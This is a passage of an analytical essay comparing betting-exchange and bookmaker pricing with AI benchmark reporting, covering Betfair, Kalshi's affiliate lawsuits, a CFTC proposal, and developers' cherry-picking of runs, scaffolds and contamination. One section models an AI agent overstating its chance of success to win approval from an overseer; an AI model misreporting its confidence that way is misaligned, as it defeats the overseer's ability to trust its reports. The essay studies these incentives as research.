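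In each case the money that Betfair holds covers the whole payout, so it cannot lose on the bet. Its commission does depend slightly on who wins. Two per cent of Jim's profit would be 6.6p, and two per cent of Alice's would be 2p, so Betfair earns 4.6p more if Italy wins. A bookmaker in Alice's position would be £4.30 better off if Italy failed to win than if it won, nearly a hundred times as much. At odds of 2, both customers stand to win the same amount and the exchange's small preference disappears. (A fee on the money staked, payable whoever won, would remove it at any odds.)

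More important, Betfair sets no odds of its own that it could shade. When Whelan looked at the Italy market, a bet of £135 would have used up everything on offer at 4.3, and the next-best offer, 4.2, would have become the displayed price. That is a small bet for a market in which customers had already traded £70,807. Anyone who thought Italy's odds were too generous could push them down by betting, without Betfair's agreement.

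The operator still decides which events to list, how much commission to charge and how finely customers may set their odds. Between 4 and 6, for example, odds must move in steps of 0.1, so nobody can ask for 4.35. Such rules affect how wide the gaps are and how easily bets are matched, but they don't favour Italy over Germany.

Betting on this match was cheap. The odds available to backers on Germany, Italy and the draw implied probabilities that added up to 100.7%, compared with 104.7% for a bookmaker that offers 1.91 on each side of an even contest.

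### Exchange odds against bookmakers' odds

Bookmakers complained early on that exchanges were unfair competition. Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams (2006), in *Market Efficiency in Person‐to‐Person Betting*, answered by comparing the two on the same 799 British horse races. The bookmakers' odds showed the usual favourite-longshot bias but, according to Whelan's summary, average odds on Betfair did not.

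Results were similar in football. In 2010, Egon Franck, Erwin Verbeek and Stephan Nüesch compared forecasts for 5,478 matches in Europe's best-known leagues. Whelan reports that they found the forecasts implied by Betfair's odds more accurate than those implied by bookmakers' odds.

Whelan's own test is much larger, though it covers only the exchange. It uses the last price traded before kick-off for a home win, an away win and a draw in 200,622 matches between 2022 and 2024. The forecast error for each outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if not, minus the implied probability. If the odds are unbiased, the errors should average zero and not depend on how high the forecast was.

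They pass. The fitted error is

$$0.0020 - 0.0041\,P,$$

where $P$ is the implied probability. For a favourite with an 80% chance, that is an overstatement of about a tenth of a percentage point. The data are also plentiful enough for the pass to mean something, unlike a single season of American football spreads. The standard error of the slope is 0.0033, which leaves little room for any bias that grows steadily with the forecast. The gap between the errors on an 80% favourite and a 20% outsider is very unlikely to exceed two-thirds of a percentage point.

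However, a careful study by Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2022), *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets*, found that Betfair's odds before kick-off in 1,004 English Premier League matches overstated favourites' chances and understated outsiders'. This is the reverse of the bias at retail bookmakers. Betting only where the odds looked too generous would have returned around 50% before costs, both in the original sample and in the 2019–20 season.

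Whelan suspects that the sample was too small or unrepresentative. Size is an issue, since with 1,004 matches the margin of error on Whelan's test would be about fourteen times as wide. But size alone doesn't explain why the betting rule kept working in a later season. The Premier League draws an unusual amount of attention, and it may have had a real bias that a sample of many leagues would dilute. The larger study deserves much more weight as evidence about exchange odds in general.

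Angelini and colleagues also found errors in the odds after the first goal. The odds overstated a favourite's chance of winning when it scored first, especially early in the match, and understated an outsider's chance when it scored first, especially late. The error was largest twenty seconds after the goal and still measurable five minutes later. An earlier study by Karen Croxson and James Reade, of 160 matches with goals just before half-time, had found that the odds adjusted correctly. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Angelini and colleagues found the odds accurate for some combinations of scorer, time and earlier odds.

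Betfair's neutrality may not account for all of its accuracy. The exchange differs from a retail bookmaker in at least two ways. It takes no position, and it lets well-informed people bet against a price they think is wrong. Either difference could explain more accurate odds, and comparing Betfair with a retail bookmaker cannot separate their effects.

### Why takers lose

Many customers can get poor value from an exchange even if it is neutral and its odds are unbiased on average. Whelan separated makers, who post offers, from takers, who accept them, by comparing each trade with the offers on screen just before it. In about 900,000 bets placed shortly before kick-off, takers lost an average of 2.5% after commission and makers gained 0.6%.

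Whelan's explanation starts from disagreement among bettors, as does the one for bookmakers' longshot odds. People who feel strongly about a bet accept the posted price to be sure of getting it. People with milder views post an offer at odds better for themselves and wait. Those whose estimate is close to the average may not bet at all. The true chance tends to lie between the back and lay prices, so people who accept a posted price usually get worse than fair odds.

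The gap lowers a taker's returns most on unlikely outcomes. Suppose that to break even, a taker must always win one percentage point more often than the true chance. Before commission, the average returns are roughly as follows.

| True chance that the taker wins | Chance needed to break even | Taker's return | Maker's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | −9% | +1% |
| 90% | 91% | −1% | +11% |

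A retail bookmaker chooses to charge people who bet on Burnley more than people who bet on Manchester City. Nobody makes that choice on an exchange, but customers who accept long odds still pay the most, though less than they would at a bookmaker. In the model that best fits Whelan's data, customers who accept odds before kick-off lose an average of about 5% on bets with a one-in-twenty chance of winning.

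The data mostly follow the model until half-time, after which longshot bets get steadily worse. By 105 minutes after kick-off (around the 87th minute of play, excluding the half-time break and stoppages), takers betting on the least likely outcomes lost about 70% of their money. Makers who had offered to bet on unlikely outcomes lost almost as much. The people on the other side of these bets made money, and simply accepting offers on strong favourites in the second half earned a small profit.

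Bettors make this error themselves, and no stake of Betfair's explains it. Whelan links it to the "Yogi Berra effect", which the economist Lionel Page named after the baseball player's line that it ain't over till it's over. Page found the same pattern in American sports on another exchange. Late in a match, people overrate the chance of a comeback, perhaps because they are betting quickly and under tension. They might also be paying for the excitement, but then we would expect similar losses earlier in the match.

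The error is large for someone who uses the odds only as a forecast. A bet that loses 70% on average wins about three-tenths as often as its odds imply, so when late odds imply a 3% chance of a comeback, the actual chance is about 1%. An exchange that gives excellent probabilities at kick-off can therefore give bad ones for unlikely outcomes an hour and a half later.

Posting offers isn't a safe way to profit from takers either. Whelan's figures cover only offers that somebody accepted, and a maker's worst offers may be the ones that get accepted first. Returns also vary so much from bet to bet that a person following a standard formula for sizing bets would stake only about 0.5% of their wealth on each.

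### A charge on consistent winners

Betfair had no stake in who won a bet, but it charged its most successful customers more. In September 2008 it introduced a charge for customers who won over many events, so that they paid at least 20% of their profits in total. In June 2011 it raised this to between 40% and 60% of future profits for customers who had lifetime profits above £250,000, had bet in more than 1,000 markets, and had paid less than 40% of those profits in commission. To avoid penalising a lucky bet, Betfair excluded any single market that had produced more than half of a customer's winnings. It expected the new charge to affect about one customer in a thousand.

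The charge could make a great difference to those customers. Brown (2014), in *The Distribution of Information in Speculative Markets*, works out the profit on a £1 bet on Samsana, the favourite in a race at Southwell in March 2012. Under the old terms, a customer would have kept at least 93p if the horse won. Under the new terms, someone paying the top rate might have kept 45p, when the bookmaker William Hill would have paid £1. (The example is extreme, because losses on other races could offset part of the charge.)

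The change made it possible to test what happens when a market loses some of its best-informed bettors. Brown collected the odds on 11,307 British and Irish races in 2011, about half before the charge and half after. Brown used bookmakers' odds on the same races as a control, in case racing became harder to predict in the second half of the year.

Some informed customers do seem to have left. Makers normally protect themselves against better-informed takers by offering everyone slightly worse odds, so odds should improve when the danger recedes. Average odds on Betfair rose from about 49 to 55 after the charge, while bookmakers' average odds barely moved. (Very unlikely horses pull both averages up.)

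Yet the forecasts became only slightly less accurate. By Brown's measure of how well the odds predicted the winner, Betfair's forecasting capacity fell by 0.7% and the bookmakers' by 0.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Betfair's fell by 0.9% on weekdays, when professional gamblers might matter more, and rose by 0.4% at weekends, but these differences were not significant either. Brown concludes that most of the information was spread among ordinary customers rather than held by the few who paid the charge.

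That seems right about the very top winners, with some reservations. Only some of them left, and an unknown number specialised in other sports. Customers who had been paying the milder 2008 charge could stay on the same terms. The control group may also hide part of the effect. If bookmakers watch Betfair when they set their odds, any information Betfair's odds lose will be missing from theirs too, and the comparison won't detect the loss. So the study shows that an exchange can lose some of its most successful customers without obvious damage, but not that it could safely drive away everyone who wins.

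A charge of this kind also gives the operator a new stake, a share in the profits of particular people, though it still has no reason to prefer one horse. Whelan gives Betfair's current terms as 20% of yearly net profits above £25,000, rising to 40% above £100,000. Betfair can impose the charge partly because customers value its size. Smaller exchanges have no such charge, but they offer fewer markets and typically wider gaps between back and lay odds, and many successful gamblers stay with Betfair.

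### Bookmakers that accept informed bets

*New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* compares the odds of two bookmakers, neither of them an exchange, on every match in six major European leagues in the 2012–13 season. SBOBet is an online firm that accepts large bets from informed customers, while Ladbrokes is a British high-street firm of the kind that deters them.

SBOBet changed its odds far more often than Ladbrokes. Changes at SBOBet predicted later changes at Ladbrokes, but not vice versa. SBOBet's odds a day before the match also helped to predict Ladbrokes' closing odds, and again the reverse was not true. SBOBet's odds forecast the results better, and both firms' odds were more accurate at kick-off than a day earlier.

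Most likely, informed people bet at SBOBet, their bets move its odds, and Ladbrokes then adjusts its own. By watching a competitor, Ladbrokes gets much the same information that other retail firms buy from Pinnacle. Refusing informed customers' bets therefore harms the accuracy of odds less than one might expect, as long as another firm accepts them. If every bookmaker refused these bets, none would have informed odds for the others to copy.

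This comparison covers only one pair of firms in one season, and they differ in costs, margins and customers as well as in whom they accept. The study also describes SBOBet as balancing its book, a business model that other bookmakers' records give good reason to doubt, but the timing of the odds changes does not depend on that description.

SBOBet takes the other side of its customers' bets and still produces the better forecasts, so taking no side is evidently not the only way to get good odds. A scorer with a position can do well if people who know better are free to bet against it and it responds when they do. Brown's result fits with this, because Betfair made winning less profitable for a few people but left everyone free to bet against its prices.

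### Exchanges that own a trader

An exchange is neutral only if neither it nor its owner bets there. That condition is starting to come into question at prediction markets, where people trade contracts on elections, economic figures, sport and much else. A typical contract pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 23 cents corresponds to a chance of about 23%.

A new exchange has trouble getting started because customers won't come if there are no offers to accept, and professional traders won't post offers until there are customers. The usual remedy is a market maker, a trader who continuously offers to take either side of a bet and hopes to earn the gap between the two prices. If no outside firm will do this, the exchange's owner can set up its own market maker. Kalshi, an American prediction market that opened in 2021, has a market-making affiliate called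 Kalshi Trading.

How much of a stake this creates depends on which bets come in. Return to Italy, and suppose that the exchange's affiliate is the maker on both sides, so it takes the places of Alice and Mary. A hundred customers accept its offers, each on a bet with a £1 backer's stake. Ignoring commission, the affiliate's results are:

| Customers' bets | If Italy wins | If Italy does not win |
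|---|---|---|
| 50 back Italy, 50 lay it | £5 profit | £0 |
| 90 back Italy, 10 lay it | £263 loss | £80 profit |

In the balanced case, the affiliate earns a little from the gap and has almost no stake in the result of the match. In the lopsided case it is a bookmaker, and its owner also runs the exchange. The owner may be able to see customers' orders before others do, decide whose orders come first and choose how strictly to enforce the rules. It may also settle disputes over the outcome.

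Several groups of customers have made roughly this complaint in court. *Complaint—Class Action* (2025), filed in New York that November by Crystal Pelayo and six others, and *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed there in January by Alexander Hallman and four others, both name Kalshi Trading as a defendant. According to the sports-media site Awful Announcing, one suit alleges that customers often bet against Kalshi's own affiliates, or against partners such as the trading firm Susquehanna, without realising it. The suit says the affiliates bet against customers whose bets differ from "Kalshi's internal projected odds".

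Kalshi says it differs from a sportsbook and needs no state gambling licence because its customers bet against one another and not against the house. That can be an accurate description of the mechanics even if the allegation is also true, since each trade matches a customer with another participant, and the affiliate is formally a participant. Neutrality depends on how much the affiliate trades, how lopsided its positions become and whether the exchange helps it. The suits' allegations do not establish any of these.

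The courts may not decide these questions either. *Illinois Judge Sends Kalshi Gambling Suit To New York* (Perera, 2026) describes the suit's main claim as being that Kalshi runs an illegal sports-gambling business while calling itself a prediction market. A court could rule on that claim without addressing whether the affiliate distorts prices.

By spring 2026, the federal court in Manhattan had combined the Pelayo and Hallman suits with an earlier one. A proposed *Stipulation to Consolidate Actions and Set Scheduling Deadlines* (2026) would add a suit by Christopher Jennings, which also names two Susquehanna companies as defendants. In April, a judge in Illinois sent a similar case to New York.

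Polymarket, Kalshi's best-known rival, has moved in the same direction. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company was recruiting for an in-house desk that could trade against its customers. Polymarket also faces a similar suit, which alleges, according to Chambers' *Sports Law 2026* (2026), that it is a sportsbook and describes itself otherwise to avoid regulation.

### The American proposal on affiliated traders

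On 30 July 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets and similar exchanges, proposed rules for this arrangement. The CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026) describes affiliations between exchanges and market makers as comparatively new and raises concerns about how an exchange will enforce its rules against a trader with the same owner. Existing rules require exchanges to minimise conflicts of interest but include little about this one. Some exchanges have adopted safeguards voluntarily, but the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that they could drop them at any time.

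The proposal would ban a trading firm from betting its own money on an exchange with the same owner, and then allow an exception for genuine market makers. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *CFTC Proposes Comprehensive Conflicts of Interest Rules for Vertically Integrated Market Structures*, set out the conditions:

- The exchange must fill the affiliate's orders last at any given price, even if the affiliate posted them first.
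- The affiliate must continuously quote prices on both sides, for minimum hours and within a maximum gap.
- It may not take directional positions, meaning bets on one outcome for their own sake, except as its duty to quote both sides requires.
- An independent outside body must monitor the affiliate's finances and the exchange's handling of conflicts, and certify every year that the affiliate meets the conditions.
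- The exchange must tell customers about the affiliate in plain language before they place any orders in a session, and customers must acknowledge the notice.

The exchange would also have to keep its staff, offices and systems separate from the affiliate's, and offer outside traders any incentives it offers the affiliate.

The cleverest of these conditions puts the affiliate last among traders offering the same odds. If the affiliate and an outside trader both offer 4.3 on Italy, the outsider gets Jim's bet, even if the affiliate posted first. The affiliate gets the bet only if it offers better odds, which benefits Jim, or if nobody else has matched its price. Its role should therefore shrink as outside market makers arrive, without anyone limiting its volume. The rule has no effect in a market that never attracts outsiders.

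The ban on directional positions is weaker than it sounds. In the example above, the affiliate quoted both sides and didn't set out to bet against Italy, but ninety of its hundred customers backed Italy, so the owner ended up £343 better off if Italy failed to win than if it won. The exception for two-sided quoting appears to permit this. A limit on the gap between the two quotes also leaves the affiliate free to move both of them. If it expected customers to back Italy, it could offer 4.0 and 4.1 when the fair odds were 4.35, shading its price much as Levitt's bookmakers did. Outside traders would quickly offer better odds in a busy market, but they might not in a quiet one, and a reader would then mistake the affiliate's price for the market's.

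Independent verification might catch this, depending on who does it. Under the proposal, the exchange would choose the outside verifier, much as a company picks its own auditor, but the verifier would have to send its certificate to the CFTC as well as to the exchange's board.

A flat ban would avoid these problems, and the CFTC asked for comments on one. It prefers an exception because markets are hard to start, which it regards as a recurring problem in prediction markets and not just one for new exchanges. That is plausible, since these exchanges keep listing new questions and each one begins with no offers. A ban would result in fewer prices, or in gaps between buying and selling prices so wide that they provide little information. Under the exception, some prices will come from a trader whose owner has a stake in the result.

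The CFTC asked the public 77 questions, including some about capping how much an affiliate may trade, which suggests that the final rules could differ a good deal. The rules were still only a proposal when the comment period ended on 5 October 2026.

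## What carries over from betting prices to AI scores

Bookmakers and AI companies both publish numbers that other people act on, and both can gain by moving those numbers. That alone doesn't show that they behave alike. Levitt's account of bookmakers implies that shading pays under three conditions:

1. The scorer knows more than its customers about the right number.
2. The customers' errors are predictable.
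3. Customers who do know the right number cannot punish the distortion enough to make it unprofitable.

### The three conditions applied to AI

The company that built a model nearly always knows more about it than the people who read its scores. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) analyses testing as a game between a developer and an evaluator, and notes that developers often have private benchmarks that outside evaluators lack. Outsiders also seldom have a second party's score to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

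This advantage shrinks with time. A business that uses a model for a month learns how well the model does that business's work, but not whether the advertised 82% was right. An auditor knows more than the public, but its advantage is smaller from the start because it depends on the audited company for much of its information.

An AI company can predict its readers' errors more easily than a bookmaker can. The bookmaker has to work out which team the public will overrate, but the company already knows that buyers and investors prefer high scores, so it only needs them to discount its score too little. Whether other scorers profit from high or low scores depends on their business. Laufer, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in a paper also called *Strategic Evaluation*, criticise the usual assumption that only the people being evaluated act strategically, and argue that institutions also design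 their evaluations out of self-interest.

A wrong AI score is harder to punish than a wrong football spread. Anyone who doubts a spread can bet against it, but someone who doubts a benchmark score can at best rerun the test, and usually lacks the details to do so. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. Where a developer and an outside party had both scored the same model on the same benchmark, the outside reports included 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' reports included none.

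Outsiders may be unable to check a score even when the test is inexpensive to run. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark study by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, required only \$245.99 of computing. But its test questions are private, and the paper acknowledges that readers cannot disprove results from such a test. It also notes that several AI providers' contracts restrict benchmarking of their services.

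A critic who manages to repeat an AI test has little to gain from correcting the score. In a betting market, traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, which is why *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts that later traders will partly undo a manipulated one. A researcher who shows that a score of 82% should have been 77% may earn some credit, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Rival companies have a stronger motive to check, but they also have a stake in the result.

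### How far a scorer will shade

A simple model shows what determines the size of the distortion. Let $t$ be the scorer's honest estimate and $r$ the score it reports. Each point reported brings in $b$, perhaps through sales or repeat business. An error costs $c$ times its square, through damage to reputation or the risk of exposure. The scorer's payoff is

$$br - c(r-t)^2 = bt + \frac{b^2}{4c} - c\left(r-t-\frac{b}{2c}\right)^2.$$

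Only the last term depends on the report. It is never positive, so the scorer does best by making it zero:

$$r = t + \frac{b}{2c}.$$

With $b = 2$ and $c = 0.2$, the shift is $2/0.4 = 5$ points. A company whose software-writing model would solve 77% of the problems under neutral settings therefore reports 82%. The extra five points gain the company 10 units, minus a penalty of 5. Doubling the penalty rate would halve the shift to 2.5 points but not remove it, because the penalty for the first fraction of a point is close to zero.

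The shift doesn't depend on the true score. A scorer with the same stake in every model would add, say, five points to each, and its ranking would still be right. The ranking can be wrong when each company scores its own model. If one company adds eight points and its rival adds two, a reader who compares the scores will misjudge the difference between the models by six points.

The same algebra gives the earlier result for a forecaster paid by Brier score. If the forecaster also receives an outside gain worth $k$ times the forecast, they add $k/2$ to their honest forecast. When $k = 0.2$, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.30 reports 0.40. The exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score by 0.01 but increases the outside gain by 0.02.

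Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that a steady gain of this kind shifts every Brier-scored forecast by the same amount. Anyone who knows that amount can subtract it, except from forecasts that have reached 100%.

But many stakes are all-or-nothing, because a reader uses the number to approve or refuse something. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, an AI agent states its chance of success, and an overseer wants to let it act alone only if that chance is at least 0.4. Approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in units of Brier score, so it will overstate its chance by up to 0.3 (the square root of 0.09). If the overseer approves every report of 0.4 or more, agents with a true chance as low as 0.1 get through. If the overseer raises the threshold to 0.7, exactly those agents with a true chance of at least 0.4 are approved.

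As a side effect of the higher bar, every agent with a true chance between 0.4 and 0.7 now reports 0.7, so nobody can infer the agent's belief from the report. The overseer has what it needs, but the report will mislead anyone who reads 0.7 as a probability.

This model assumes a squared penalty, which is why some shading is always worthwhile in it. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on French and English language models, makes a different assumption about contamination, which means letting test material into a model's training data. It assumes that any contamination brings a fixed penalty plus one proportional to its amount. Depending on the numbers, developers either all abstain or all contaminate to the same level. Because the benefit comes from beating the average, developers who contaminate equally gain no advantage over one another but still incur the penalties.

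In the example of the 77% model, the company nets 5 units from its five-point exaggeration, so a fixed penalty of more than 5 units for any deliberate exaggeration, however small, would make honesty the better choice. This works only if someone can establish that the exaggeration was deliberate.

### Whether readers can correct for a known stake

A reader who knows $b$ and $c$ can subtract five points from 82 and recover 77. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, applies the same reasoning to managers who inflate company earnings, drawing on a 1989 paper by the economist Jeremy Stein. Investors correct for the inflation, so they lose no information. Yet the managers cannot stop inflating, because investors would mark down an honest report too. In the AI example, readers would take an honest 77 for 72.

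Jiang thinks this result does not fit the evidence, and turns to a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which investors are unsure how much a manager gains from a high price. Readers can then correct for the inflation only on average. Suppose half of all companies add ten points to their scores and half add nothing. A reader who subtracts five from every score gets the average right but is off by five points for each company. A sensible reader will also give less weight to all the scores, including those that were not inflated.

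On this theory, disclosing the stake should help a good deal. Jiang cites evidence from American executive-pay disclosures in 2006 that investors respond more to earnings reports when they are less uncertain about managers' incentives. Whoever pays the scorer could go further and cancel a known stake, in the forecasting example by charging the forecaster 0.2 times the forecast. If the payer's estimate of $k$ is wrong by up to 0.04, the forecast will be wrong by at most 0.02. Boutilier derives similar limits for a broad class of scoring rules.

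Experiments on disclosure have been less encouraging. The best known is by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, who had examined the jars closely, gave them advice. Some advisors earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the experimenters told only some of the guessers about this. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the averages:

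| | Advisor paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | \$15.62 | \$16.79 | \$16.95 |
| Advice given | \$16.48 | \$20.16 | \$24.16 |
| Guess | \$14.21 | \$16.81 | \$18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | \$5.25 | \$5.14 | \$6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict made the advice worse. Advisors with a conflict exaggerated by about \$3 when it was hidden and about \$7 when it was disclosed. Compared with having no conflict, a disclosed conflict raised the advice by nearly \$8 but widened the gap between the advice and the recipient's guess by only about \$4.

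Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examine two explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Advisors may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or they may feel free to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. The algebra above includes neither response. In that model, readers subtract a constant, and the scorer's best shift stays at five points.

The experiment is better evidence about advisors than about readers. The jars were worth \$18.16 on average, and even well-motivated students undervalued them, so inflated advice sometimes pushed guesses towards the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off than without it. Cain's next study used house prices, which people could judge better, and kept each of its 261 participants in the same pairing for four rounds. A later replication again found that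 disclosure made advice more biased. Neither house-price study found much effect on the accuracy of guesses, but in the combined results, people receiving advice earned less with disclosure.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because guessers got feedback, advisors had reputations to protect or guessers could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisors knew the true value to within a narrow range, so any advice outside that range was plainly a lie.

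That objection is a serious one for AI scores. A company that gives its model more time or more attempts can usually defend the choice, and may believe in it. Reputation can't reliably replace proof either. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports another coin-jar experiment, in which clients' ratings curbed self-serving advice only when the conflict of interest was undisclosed.

Readers trust work less when they learn of a conflict of interest, but the loss of trust doesn't seem proportional to the size of the stake. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed economists and members of the American public about research findings. Learning of a conflict reduced trust by 28% on average. A consulting fee of \$1 million reduced it by 44%, and a fee a hundredth that size, \$10,000, reduced it by 37%. Control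 over the work mattered more. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when the company waived that right.

The near-indifference to the size of the fee looks like a mistake if researchers sell their conclusions, but more reasonable if the bias is unintended, which is how Barrios and colleagues interpret it. The valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues also found no significant difference between payment methods. If the bias is unintended, $b$ is not simply a sum of money, and a reader who knows the exact fee still won't know how many points to subtract.

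Disclosure adds little when a company announces a benchmark result on launch day, because every reader knows who gains. It matters more when a tie or arrangement is hidden, as in the disputes over FrontierMath and Llama 4 that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites.

### Where the comparison fails

A bookmaker loses money when it is badly wrong, so it needs an accurate private estimate before it can afford to shade its price. The price it publishes therefore stays fairly close to that estimate. A benchmark's owner has no one betting against it, so nobody wins money from it if it publishes a score of 82% that should have been 60%.

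The model's $t$ may therefore not exist for an AI score. A company can publish 82% without having tried neutral settings, in which case it has no more accurate figure to reveal. The small skews in football spreads also don't suggest that AI scores are nearly right, because AI scores have no equivalent of the 52.4% ceiling that limits those skews.

Economists detected shading in betting prices by comparing them with the events that settled the bets. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size, so a shift of 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 outcomes to detect and a shift of 5 takes roughly 400. Forecasts about AI can accumulate outcomes too, but no later event confirms or refutes a score of 82% on 500 programming problems. The nearest substitute is another test, and when two tests disagree, either could be wrong.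 Reuel and colleagues identified 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported on the same measure. In 52% of these groups, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The study did not allow for sampling error, and different settings could explain many of the gaps, so the result is evidence of how much room scorers have to shade their scores but does not show how many did so.

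Some AI benchmarks do wait for later events. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) scores tools that suggest software changes based on whether developers act on the suggestions. Faking those scores would require changing the behaviour of thousands of independent developers. Developers' actions are still a weaker check than the final score of a football match, because developers may act on bad advice or ignore good advice. The paper recommends using its scores alongside other kinds of evaluation.

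Betfair's accurate odds don't show that a neutral evaluator would produce accurate scores, because an exchange pools many people's opinions and an evaluator drawn by lot contributes only one. Using several evaluators would supply some of the missing information, if they don't share the same stake. Lovén and Tarkoma note that if every reporter inflates by the same amount, the reports look just like honest reports of a higher value. For example, three auditors who all want the same company's business next year could agree closely on a score that is too high.

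### Lessons for AI scores

The betting evidence gives reason to expect that scorers tend to err in their own favour when they have a stake, know more than their readers and have little fear of being corrected. These errors can be too small to notice in any one result. The evidence doesn't show what percentage to deduct from an AI score.

Like the comparison of SBOBet with Ladbrokes, it also suggests that the freedom to challenge a number can matter as much as the scorer's neutrality. An AI company can allow such challenges by publishing its settings, letting outsiders repeat the test and responding when their results differ. Critics can't profit as bettors do, so someone would probably have to pay them.

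Limiting the scorer's discretion should also help, even if the scorer keeps its stake in the result. Barrios and colleagues pooled reviews of medical research and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results in the sponsor's favour. The gap was much larger among observational studies, where researchers have many choices about whom to compare and how, than among randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the treatment. The two kinds of study differ in other ways, so discretion may not explain the whole gap. But an AI company could limit its own choices by registering its test plan before seeing any results. The field for a link to such a plan was empty in the collection Reuel and colleagues assembled.

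## Benchmarks that AI companies run on their own models

A company that has registered no test plan can wait until it has seen several results and then decide which one to call the score. This can make its model look much better without the company reporting anything false. For example, the maker of the software-writing model that solves 77% of 500 problems under neutral settings can rewrite the instructions, add tools, allow more computing time, repeat the whole test and keep the best run, compare the model with weaker rivals, and leave out the benchmark on which it came third.

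### Prompts, tools and connections

Some of these choices matter much more than others. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* starts with GPQA Diamond, a test with a simple format and 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Four popular programs for running the test each word the instructions differently. Their default temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) range from 0 to 1. Epoch tried different instructions and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models and got average scores between 74% and 80%.

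A company could announce the 80% score, but it would be wrong to attribute that score to the wording. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings differed by about as much. With only 198 questions, chance alone can change a score by several points.

Settings have a larger effect when the model works as an agent, taking many steps by itself. SWE-bench Verified tests a model on fixing 500 real bugs in open-source software. This requires a scaffold, software that gives the model instructions and lets it open files and run programs. Changing only the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15.

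Scores also depend on how the tester connects to the model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 points on the same benchmark from using its newer interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, where the model deals with a simulated customer.

A company can fairly give its own model the best scaffold, and customers who will use that scaffold want to know the result. Epoch recommends leading commercial scaffolds for measuring the most that models can do, and a standard scaffold for comparing them. A chart that mixes the two can mislead. Suppose two models would each solve 77% of the problems with a standard scaffold, and one company spends a month building a scaffold that raises its own model's score by 8 points. Its chart will show an 8-point lead, but a customer who uses a different scaffold may see none of it.

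Companies sometimes leave out problems as well. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems on its o3 and o4-mini models because of trouble with its testing infrastructure. A model that solves 367 of the 477 scores 77%. On all 500, it would score between 73.4% (if it failed the other 23) and 78% (if it solved them). Readers can work out this range only if the company reports how many problems it ran, as OpenAI did.

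### The best of ten runs

A company that repeats a test and reports the highest score benefits from luck. If ten runs are equally good and their scores vary only by chance along a bell curve, the highest will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

To see why, measure scores in standard deviations from the mean. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the chance that a single run scores below $x$, and $\varphi(x)$ the height of the bell curve at $x$. The chance that all ten runs score below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{10}$. The slope of that function gives the distribution of the highest score, whose average is

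$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx \approx 1.54.$$

The same method gives the result for other numbers of runs.

| Runs | Average of the best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Most of the gain comes early. A hundred runs cost ten times as much as ten and add less than one more standard deviation.

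How much picking the best run raises the score depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose the software-writing model always solves 335 of the 500 problems, never solves 65, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. It averages 385, or 77%. Only the results on those 100 problems change from run to run, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$ problems, or one percentage point. The best of ten runs will average about 78.5%.

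That is a small gain for ten times the computing. The gain is bigger if the runs also differ in prompt, scaffold or model version. If the scores then have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs scores 81.6% on average, close to the 82% the company announced.

Repeating the winning run would help show whether it won by luck or because its settings are better. The repeat will score about 77% on average if the win was luck, and will stay near 82% if the settings are better. Even then, the rivals in the chart may never have had ten sets of settings tried on them.

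The company could also have averaged its ten runs to get a more reliable score. The average of ten equally good runs varies less than a third as much as a single run. Readers seldom learn how the company used its runs. According to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), announcements of new models give no confidence intervals for their benchmark gains, so it is unclear whether the gains are larger than chance would produce.

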